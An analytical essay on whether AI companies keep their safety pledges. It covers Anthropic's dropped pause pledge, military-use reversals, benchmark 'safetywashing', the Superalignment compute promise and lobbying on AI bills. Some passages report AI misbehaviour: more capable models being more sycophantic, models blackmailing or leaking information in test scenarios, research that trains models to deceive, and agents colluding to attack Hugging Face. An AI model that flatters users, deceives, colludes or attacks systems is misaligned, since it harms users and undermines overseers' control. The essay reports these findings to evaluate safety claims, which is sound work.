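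Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for enormous training runs, would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. The prediction largely came true within 20 months, although they expected companies to discard the policies easily, whereas Karnofsky describes a year of effort. Their explanation remains unproven, because his account shows no investor demanding the change. A company could reach the same decision because its leaders believed that staying ahead served its mission.

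Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. GovAI agrees that the collective action problem is real, but argues that if Anthropic is right that only regulation can solve it, the company should campaign harder for strong rules than it has.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI adopted the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards after a rival's risky release. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

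OpenAI described the clause in its announcement and adopted it before treating any model as High in biology, so the timing looks better than Anthropic's. The clause is also narrower than dropping a pledge, since the normal rule stands until a rival takes a specific action. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether all the conditions hold. The last condition also offers little protection, because safeguards can be better than a reckless rival's and still be poor.

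The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors. The Institute does not say in its summary which companies weakened a pledge and which voided one, so the accusation needs checking against the text of each company's pledge.

Google DeepMind's case resembles Anthropic's but came earlier. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take additional steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without them. In February 2025, it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether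 others adopted them too. This weakens the promise, though the original already allowed an alternative to pausing.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold and to withhold any that reached "high". To confirm the institute's finding, a reader could check whether Meta's later framework keeps both commitments, and whether they still apply when rivals go ahead. Meanwhile, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, and the institute praised its framework for giving more detail about risks. A company can improve its grade while weakening its most important promise, so the higher grade doesn't settle whether Meta weakened its commitments.

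Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. That may make the graders harsher about a dropped pledge, but it doesn't affect whether the company has removed the pledge's wording.

### The bans on military use

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies once broadly prohibited military work, but "boy oh boy has that changed". The companies changed these promises in quite different ways.

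In January 2024 OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from the uses its policy prohibited, but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. The company presented the new policy as clearer and more readable, and the news site The Intercept drew attention to the deletion, so OpenAI does badly on the first question. By December it had a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve defences against drones. OpenAI could argue that defensive work was compatible with the remaining ban, but this work would have been much harder to reconcile with the old wording.

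Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, banned military use. In November 2024, Meta announced an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors, while keeping the ban for others. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model. Meta had few ways to enforce the ban once people had downloaded the models, so the commitment probably restricted military use less than it appeared to. Even so, Meta chose to help users it had previously excluded, and said it was doing so to support the United States and its allies.

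Google's reversal was the most explicit. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two executives explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Under the new promise, Google could probably defend a weapons contract that would plainly have broken the old one.

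The defence that the companies learned something new is weaker here than for the pause pledge. Karnofsky could point to tests that gave unclear answers and targets nobody could reach. No comparable technical discovery made it impossible to refuse military customers. The companies could reasonably have changed their minds about whether democracies' armed forces should use AI, but that is a change in moral and political judgement. The change also opened a large market, so we can't infer much about their motives from it.

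Narrower limits are also harder to check. An outsider who finds a military contract can show that a company broke a ban on all military work, but checking a ban on certain military uses requires knowing what the armed forces did with the system. Anthropic, which later refused some of the Pentagon's terms, keeps limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute reports that when interviewers asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. He may be right about what the limit allows, but a company can't offer much assurance that a customer respected the limit if it doesn't know how the customer used its product.

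### Can keeping a promise alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that a careful developer that stops while others continue may leave the world in more danger than if it had kept going. Anthropic says the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the rest.

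The argument that pausing alone makes the world less safe can be true. Pausing can raise the chance of a catastrophe because careless rivals gain influence, and the argument holds only if this increase is larger than the one from releasing a model without adequate safeguards. If releasing the model adds 0.1 percentage points and pausing adds 0.3, the company should continue. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real company.

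The argument becomes weaker as the model becomes more dangerous. If a release would add five percentage points of risk, the company's influence would have to remove more than five to justify it. The argument therefore works best when the risk is modest or doubtful, which is also where Karnofsky's grey zone lies. It works badly for models that might be extremely dangerous, which would most need a pause and which the 2023 pledge was meant to cover.

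It also seems to overstate how far a pause would set Anthropic back. In version 1.0, Anthropic planned to keep its partners' access to existing models during a pause while it worked on the missing safeguards, so it would have kept some revenue and could have continued safety research with the models it had. Because falling behind for three months is much less serious than falling behind for three years, Anthropic could have promised a delay long enough to finish a safeguard within reach, but not an indefinite stop. That would have preserved some of the pressure that Karnofsky thinks worked so well in 2025.

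A pause might also change what others do. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and could have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate Anthropic would instead look deluded, and that the leader of a race is better placed to propose a draw than someone who has dropped out. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance.

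Perhaps the biggest problem is that every company can use the argument. Each can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and each judges the value of its own influence. If they all weaken their safeguards to keep up with the least careful company, that company sets the standard for everyone, which is the result Anthropic says it wants to avoid. The Future of Life Institute found the same problem in the companies' recent support for a possible slowdown. Each would act only if several others, including companies in China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, and none committed to going first.

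If Anthropic's later argument is right, the company promised in 2023 to do something that could make the world less safe. Either it expected conditions to be different by the time the promise mattered, or it valued the promise for other reasons and expected to revise it.

Anthropic gives the first explanation. It says it hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help. Karnofsky's account is closer to the second. He worked on the general idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. A substantial voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. He wanted companies to agree on what safety would require and then "figure something out" if AI advanced quickly without regulation in place.

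The promise still helped to produce better safeguards, and other companies adopted similar policies. But people also trusted Anthropic more because they believed it would stop. If its leaders thought that was unlikely, they should have corrected the impression while it was helping them. Karnofsky's admissions don't establish what those leaders privately believed in 2023, so they are weak evidence of deception and better evidence that Anthropic let a useful misunderstanding continue.

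Anthropic should have foreseen the competition. In its 2023 introduction to these policies, which Karnofsky quotes, METR asked what would happen if cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. It suggested that a company could continue in some of these cases if it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky also recalls that many people at the time called a voluntary pause unrealistic. Anthropic had already considered rivals, since version 1.0 of its policy didn't accept their dangerous models as an excuse for its own. It had also promised to prepare its finances for a pause.

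A company that makes a promise in the middle of a race can't very convincingly cite its competitors as the reason for dropping it. Anthropic had less reason to foresee that years of testing would leave the biological danger so uncertain, or that the American government would turn so strongly against regulation. So Karnofsky's explanation excuses more of the revision than Kaplan's does.

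## Test whether work called safety research improves safety

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge partly on the grounds that a developer that stops building models loses its ability to do safety research. The strength of that reason depends on whether the research improves safety. A company can call a project safety work because its safety team did it, or because a model's score on a safety test went up, even if the project did little for safety in particular.

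Outsiders can examine the tests fairly well, since they can run many of them without the company's permission. They have more difficulty finding out how many people and how much computing power a company gives to safety, because the company holds most of those records.

### Separating safety scores from ability scores

In 2024, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published *Safetywashing*, which shares its title with the LessWrong post that popularized the word. The paper presents a four-step method for checking whether the models that do well on a safety benchmark are simply the models that do well on everything.

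1. **Collect ability scores.** They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. **Standardise the scores.** From each model's score on a benchmark, they subtracted the average of all the models and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread: *z* = (score − average) ÷ standard deviation. This stops a benchmark with a wide range of scores from swamping the others.
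3. **Combine them into one capabilities score.** This is a weighted sum, *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂. The weights are the "first principal component", which means the weights that spread the models as far apart as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Models that are good at one of these benchmarks tend to be good at the rest, so the sum works as a rough measure of general ability. It captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores.
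4. **Compare two rankings.** They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. If no models tie, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, Σ means "add up over all models" and *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

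The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation. An invented example with five models shows how it works. Rank 1 is the best.

| Ability rank | Safety rank on benchmark A | Safety rank on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

On benchmark A, only the last two models change places. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A company could probably raise its score on this benchmark just by training a more capable model. Advertising that rise as progress on safety would be safetywashing.

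On benchmark B the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. More able models do slightly worse, but with only five models this is very weak evidence that general ability alone doesn't explain a high score. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 82 give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.3, and only 5 give 0.9 or more.

### What Ren and colleagues found

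The table gives some of the correlations for chat models, multiplied by 100. Ren and colleagues reversed measures where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
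| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used in research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

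They call anything below 40% low. The ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS, at 82.2%, follows general ability more closely than a typical ability benchmark follows another. The comparison is slightly unfair to ETHICS, because a test usually correlates better with a combined score than with one other noisy test. Even so, it is hard to treat 82.2% as evidence that ETHICS measures something separate from general ability. Some members of the team had helped create ETHICS, so they were willing to publish a result that counted against their own work.

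ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, which is largely a matter of knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what the model does. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction tentatively and warn against relying on it without measuring, because plausible arguments about which benchmarks were distinct from ability had often been wrong.

The negative results are perhaps the most useful for judging companies. More capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A company whose newest model is more capable but less sycophantic has gone against that trend, and so has a better claim to have made progress on safety.

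The paper also gives an example of a company using the wrong measure. BBQ is a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a fair model should decline to guess. In the other version, which BBQ includes for comparison, the text does contain the answer, so the questions mostly test reading. The reading version has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, against −37.3% for the ambiguous one. Ren and colleagues write that Google DeepMind reported results on the reading version as a safety measure, which they call a mistake. Nothing in the paper shows that Google meant to mislead anyone.

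"Safetywashing" concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely track models' general ability. It also concludes that alignment theory, meaning abstract argument about how advanced AI might go wrong, is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. The correlations between benchmark scores and general ability support the first conclusion much better than the second. They show that the theory's arguments predict benchmark results badly, but a danger can be real before anybody has built a good benchmark for it.

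### Newer results from AI agents

The chat models in that study are from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for current models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran a related check on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It used four benchmarks for agents and measured ability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Ren and colleagues had examined GPQA as a safety benchmark and found that it measured ability.

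Wang and colleagues confirm that some safety scores follow ability, but their results also show that a benchmark's correlation with ability can depend on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and said and judges whether the agent acted unsafely. Across 20 models, the benchmark's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. When they scored only how often a model correctly judged harmless records to be harmless, the correlation was 0.16. A company could therefore choose a scoring method that makes the same test look like a measure of ability or of something else.

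A worse problem with R-Judge's headline score is that a program answering "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, scores 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The correlations also depend on which models are tested. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their largest correlations are unlikely to be flukes of this kind, but their weaker ones could easily change with a different set of models.

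The newer study partly supports the finding that ability can make some behaviour worse. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more able models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Across a larger set of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too great to tell whether the relationship had weakened.

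Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar ability scores could differ a lot in safety, and that the differences were partly associated with which company made the model. This mildly supports companies' claims that their safety work matters, since ability alone would not produce the pattern. It doesn't prove that safety work caused the differences, and each company contributed only a few models. The study is also a preprint by independent researchers who ran each model once per benchmark. They didn't retest ETHICS, TruthfulQA or the sycophancy benchmark, so the study neither supports nor contradicts the 2024 figures for those.

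### What a correlation can't settle

A property that improves as models become more able can still matter. If more able models give fewer false medical answers, patients benefit whatever the cause. The company can fairly say that its new model is more accurate, but that evidence doesn't justify crediting its safety research or suggesting that the model is safer overall, since the same ability may also help somebody build a weapon. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2, a much older model, because GPT-2 was incapable of helping to design a weapon.

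Successful safety research can even create a high correlation between safety and capability. Suppose one company invents a good defence against jailbreaks and every later model uses it. The later models are also more capable, so resistance to jailbreaks becomes correlated with capability. Someone who knew only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the defence had contributed nothing. Ren and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest that researchers should then move on to problems that gains in capability won't solve.

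A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation with general ability close to zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation shows only that the benchmark measures something other than general ability.

The correlation also compares different models, whereas much safety research tries to improve one model. The study's own example is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence *c* and is right a share *p* of the time, it works out as

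(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A weak model that is right 60% of the time, with 60% confidence in each answer, would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.24. A stronger model that is right 95% of the time, with 85% confidence in each answer, would have a much better score of 0.0575, even though its confidence is ten percentage points too low. Comparing the two models by Brier score therefore mostly shows which is more accurate. In the study's language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that leaves out the second part.

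Now suppose researchers retrain the stronger model to say 95%. Its Brier score falls from 0.0575 to 0.0475, and all of the improvement is in calibration, so the score would be a good measure for that experiment. Ren and colleagues agree in principle, but reply that researchers tend to forget such restrictions on a benchmark's use once it becomes popular, and the BBQ case suggests that this concern is reasonable.

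Testing a claim that a technique improves safety requires comparing the same model with and without it, on both safety and ability. One example is unlearning, which tries to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes an experiment that cut a model's score on hazardous biology and hacking questions nearly to the level of random guessing. The model lost very little on ordinary benchmarks, so a change in general ability can't explain the drop. It would still be worth checking whether an attacker could restore the knowledge.

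A claim that a whole new model is safer needs a different comparison, with other models of similar ability. If the new model is no safer than they are, the company has probably done little more than keep up with the trend.

### What companies choose to study

Neither benchmark study shows much about the research a company decides to do. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Delaney and colleagues, at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead counted papers, finding 80 on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic, then asked how each topic affects a company's reputation, its regulatory burden and the usefulness of its products.

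| Topic | Papers | Main incentive or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more useful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help build better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help satisfy regulators, though a failed test looks bad |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Limits on it could make agents less useful |
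| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Unlearning | 2 | May help show regulators that a model is safe |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | May alarm the public and invite regulation or lawsuits |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Hard to say which company is to blame for a failure |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little publicity value, but may allow wider use |

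The largest topic is also the one where safety and sales are hardest to separate. In its main technique, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers like the ones they rate highly. Researchers developed this as a safety method, and it turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. The topic also includes more speculative ideas, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer the methods that pay off quickly. A method that earns money may still improve safety, but a company's enthusiasm for it is weak evidence that the company cares about safety.

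They identified three topics that had few papers and that companies were unlikely to become much more interested in: systems that are safe by design, models built to misbehave, and safety among several AI systems. Work on the second topic includes deliberately training a model to deceive, then testing whether safety training removes the deception. A company that does this creates evidence that its technology can go wrong, which a regulator or a plaintiff could use. Anthropic's researchers nevertheless pioneered this work, which counts in the company's favour.

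The count of zero for research on safety among several AI systems looks worse since July 2026, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Delaney and colleagues had listed collusion between AI systems as a danger of this type. But their count ended two years before the attack, so it can't show that OpenAI was still neglecting the subject.

The count also leaves out unpublished work, and companies have a decent reason to keep some robustness research secret, since attackers could learn from it. The search missed relevant DeepMind work on groups of agents because the papers' titles lacked the right keywords or their first authors worked elsewhere. The count also gives a short paper the same weight as a year-long project, so it reflects what companies publish more than what they spend.

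Later counts use wider definitions of safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI released up to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with the high-risk areas the study searched for, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

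That 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not only of those about safety, and the universities' figure was just 6%. In the same data, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so it would be wrong to say that companies neglect safety research compared with academics. Strauss and colleagues have a better case on particular harms. They found six company papers on subjects such as persuasion and sycophancy, and none on users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. Companies hold the records of real conversations that such research needs, and those records could also help people sue the companies.

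Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found much the same gap. They searched the technical documents of seven model families, and papers from leading AI conferences, for signs of interest in various risks. In 2025, about 10 of some 18,000 conference papers concerned harm to users' thinking or mental health. One reason they suggest is that companies have no obvious financial motive to encourage people to use a chatbot less. This is plausible, but they admit that their list of reasons rests heavily on their own perceptions. They also note that these harms are harder to detect than a violent image, which could discourage even researchers with no commercial interest.

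*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that safety research grew from 0.5% of papers at ten major conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Direct harm to society comes up in 11% of the safety papers and 78% of the ethics papers. Part of this difference arises because the study put each paper in a single category and defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so many papers about such harm could not count as safety. The more concerning finding here is that 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, so most of the field's evidence of progress depends on how well its tests work.

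### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

Counts of papers don't measure the resources behind them. In 2023 OpenAI promised that, over the next four years, it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to working out how to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity together. It set up a Superalignment team to do this work.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within hours of each other in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*), and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike said publicly that he resigned because the company had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also complained that his team had run short of computing power.

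Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised computing power. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips that train AI models, and its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately answer Quartz's request for comment. Leike's complaint gives the report some support from a named person in a position to know, but it didn't include a figure.

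OpenAI's wording would make a breach hard to prove. Suppose it had 100,000 chips in 2023. It might have meant that the team would have 20,000 of them throughout the four years, or that the team would get the equivalent of 20,000 chips running for one year, an average of 5,000 over the four. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have left most of that computing until the end, so giving the team very little in the first year would not have broken the promise. The words "to date" also fixed the amount at the 2023 level. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total.

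The team's end is harder to explain away. OpenAI could say that it gave the computing power to alignment researchers elsewhere in the company, but it would have to publish how much they received to support that claim. Without such a figure, it is reasonable to conclude that the pledge probably failed. The evidence for this is fairly good, but most of it comes from anonymous sources.

Resignations are weaker evidence about resources. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Researchers in this field get many job offers, and a departure alone doesn't show why someone left. A resignation is more informative when the person makes a specific, checkable complaint, as Leike did about computing power. His departure was also a bigger loss for OpenAI than for the field, because he went to Anthropic to continue similar work.

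### Figures that would make such a promise checkable

Three kinds of information would help an outsider judge the next pledge of this sort.

| Information | What the company should publish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People who spend most of their time on safety research, and how many joined and left during the year | It could count everyone who works on making the chatbot polite |
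| Computing power | Chip-hours that safety research used each quarter, beside the company's total | It could add the cost of running filters and monitors on its products |
| Authority to delay a release | Who has it, how often they used it, and whether anyone overruled them | It could give a team the right to object but no power to stop anything |

Some companies already publish part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both name the final decision-makers in their safety frameworks, so outsiders can see who has authority, but not whether a safety researcher has ever persuaded those people to wait. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it watched. This estimate is more precise than the Superalignment pledge because OpenAI said what the 20% was a share of, but it covers computing power used for a safeguard, not for research.

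Companies listed in the United States must report their research and development spending and number of employees in their stock-market filings. The rules don't require them to list safety spending or staff separately, so an investor would have to ask for those figures.

A company can reasonably decline to publish every detail, since rivals could learn a lot about its plans from its total computing power. But the company could show an independent auditor the usage logs and publish only the share that went to safety research, much as it lets accountants see its books. Ren and colleagues describe how research can pass for safety work just because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. The auditor would therefore need a written definition of safety research from the start. Otherwise the company could reach 20% by moving the people who make its chatbot more pleasant into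 the safety department.

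## Compare public calls for regulation with lobbying

Companies also make safety claims to lawmakers, often by asking to be regulated. An executive can ask for regulation in a speech without saying what the rules should contain. Once a legislator writes a bill, the company has to say which duties it would accept, often in a letter that anyone can read.

A researcher can start by listing exactly what the executive asked for in a speech, such as a licence, a test, an audit or a penalty. The next step is to find the company's position on a bill from about the same time, and the clause in that bill that would have provided each thing. Letters and proposed amendments are the best evidence because they contain reasons and wording. Legislative committees often list who supported and opposed a bill. Lobbying disclosures are less informative, because the quarterly reports required by US federal law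 show which bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Election filings show who gave money to a political group, although some non-profits that campaign don't have to name their donors. Bills also change as they move through a legislature, so a researcher should compare each letter with the version of the bill its author had seen.

People misread this evidence when they treat opposition to a bill as opposition to all regulation, or when they attribute a trade body's position or an executive's private donations to the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to California's governor in 2024 to oppose an AI safety bill, but its letter isn't evidence of what any particular AI company wanted. Technology trade associations opposed an early version of another California bill, SB 813, which the California State Assembly analysed, while OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the final version.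 A company might let its trade association fight a law that it praises in public, so it is worth checking whether the company ever publicly disagreed with the association.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023, Sam Altman told the U.S. Congress that he wanted an agency that could license the most powerful AI systems and "take that license away". A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported what OpenAI had told European officials the year before.

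In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a "high-risk" system. The draft law set requirements for high-risk systems on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for exceptions for some uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting exam questions, and for freedom to update its systems for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

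The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so the documents don't show how much difference OpenAI made. OpenAI said it had commented at policymakers' request.

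Whether OpenAI contradicted Altman is less clear. The paper came eight months before his testimony, and a company could coherently want a licence for the most powerful systems while opposing a label that covered many weaker ones. The better criticism is that OpenAI preferred much lighter duties. It wanted officials to rely, instead of the amendment, on another part of the Act, which required companies to mark AI-made content and tell users when they were dealing with an AI. According to Perrigo, OpenAI also listed its own safeguards, called its approach "industry-leading" and seemed to suggest that this was enough to avoid the high-risk label. A Commission source said of an earlier meeting that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

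### Two letters about SB 1047

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to the California State Assembly, one version would have required developers to assess their models' risks, subject to outside audits, before using or releasing them. A new state division would have overseen the process.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but not to what the plans had to contain,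 and he proposed no amendments.

Kwon pointed instead to three federal bills that OpenAI supported. By his description, one would give Congress's backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. He did not describe any of them as imposing a duty on OpenAI or requiring a revocable licence. This is the widest gap in the record between what OpenAI asked for and what it backed. Kwon's argument for federal rules was reasonable, and he accepted that states could legislate on deepfakes and biased hiring. But Congress had passed no law of the kind Altman described, so in practice Kwon was asking California to wait for one.

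In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators adopted all of Anthropic's proposed amendments. A month later, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom which of those amendments the legislature had adopted. The table compares the two letters.

| Subject | What Anthropic asked for in July | The bill in August, as Anthropic described it |
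|---|---|---|
| New state agency for frontier models | Abolish it | Gone, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Enforcement before any harm | Only for missing or unimplemented safety plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Much narrower, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Make the quality of the company's safety plan a factor | Liability connected to the quality of the plan |
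| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Remove | Not addressed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days instead of 72 hours | Not addressed |
| Whistleblower protection | Limit it to false statements and breaches of the safety plan, and leave out contractors' staff | Not addressed |

Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. This was roughly consistent with its position in July, when it had promised full support only if it got everything it asked for. Newsom vetoed the bill.

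*Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's list of what AI companies said and what they then did, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for companies "to only be fined after a catastrophic event occurs". The July letter shows this is overstated, since Anthropic would have let the state act earlier against a company that published no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it. ControlAI is right that Anthropic wanted much weaker enforcement. Under Anthropic's version, a company could have written a poor plan, followed it honestly and faced no penalty until somebody got hurt. Liability is also a poor deterrent to catastrophes, because one could easily cost more than the responsible company is worth. ControlAI doesn't mention the August letter.

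Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Anthropic's position was therefore unusual among the large developers, even considering how much it asked legislators to remove.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption

After the veto, Wiener wrote SB 53. In a California State Senate release, his office said the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". In August 2025 a committee cut a requirement for outside audits, which would not have started until 2030, and raised the size limit from $100 million to $500 million (nomadsvagabonds, *The Safe Harbor Trap*). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September but said it would prefer federal rules.

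Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the bill had lost its audit requirement, and a year later Amodei asked Congress to require such audits. This doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the requirement removed. In its August 2024 letter, the company had mentioned outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, as Fortune (2025) noted when Newsom signed it. In an August letter quoted by PYMNTS, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code is tied to a law, but the federal agreements are voluntary, so the proposal could have let OpenAI satisfy a binding state law with a voluntary promise to a federal agency. Lehane didn't mention SB 53 by name, according to Villpress' *Anthropic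 endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*, so some later accounts go slightly too far in calling OpenAI an opponent of the bill.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position on it but worried about its effect on smaller firms. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's author, replied that he had written it to exclude them. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law after Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December, when their support could no longer help it pass.

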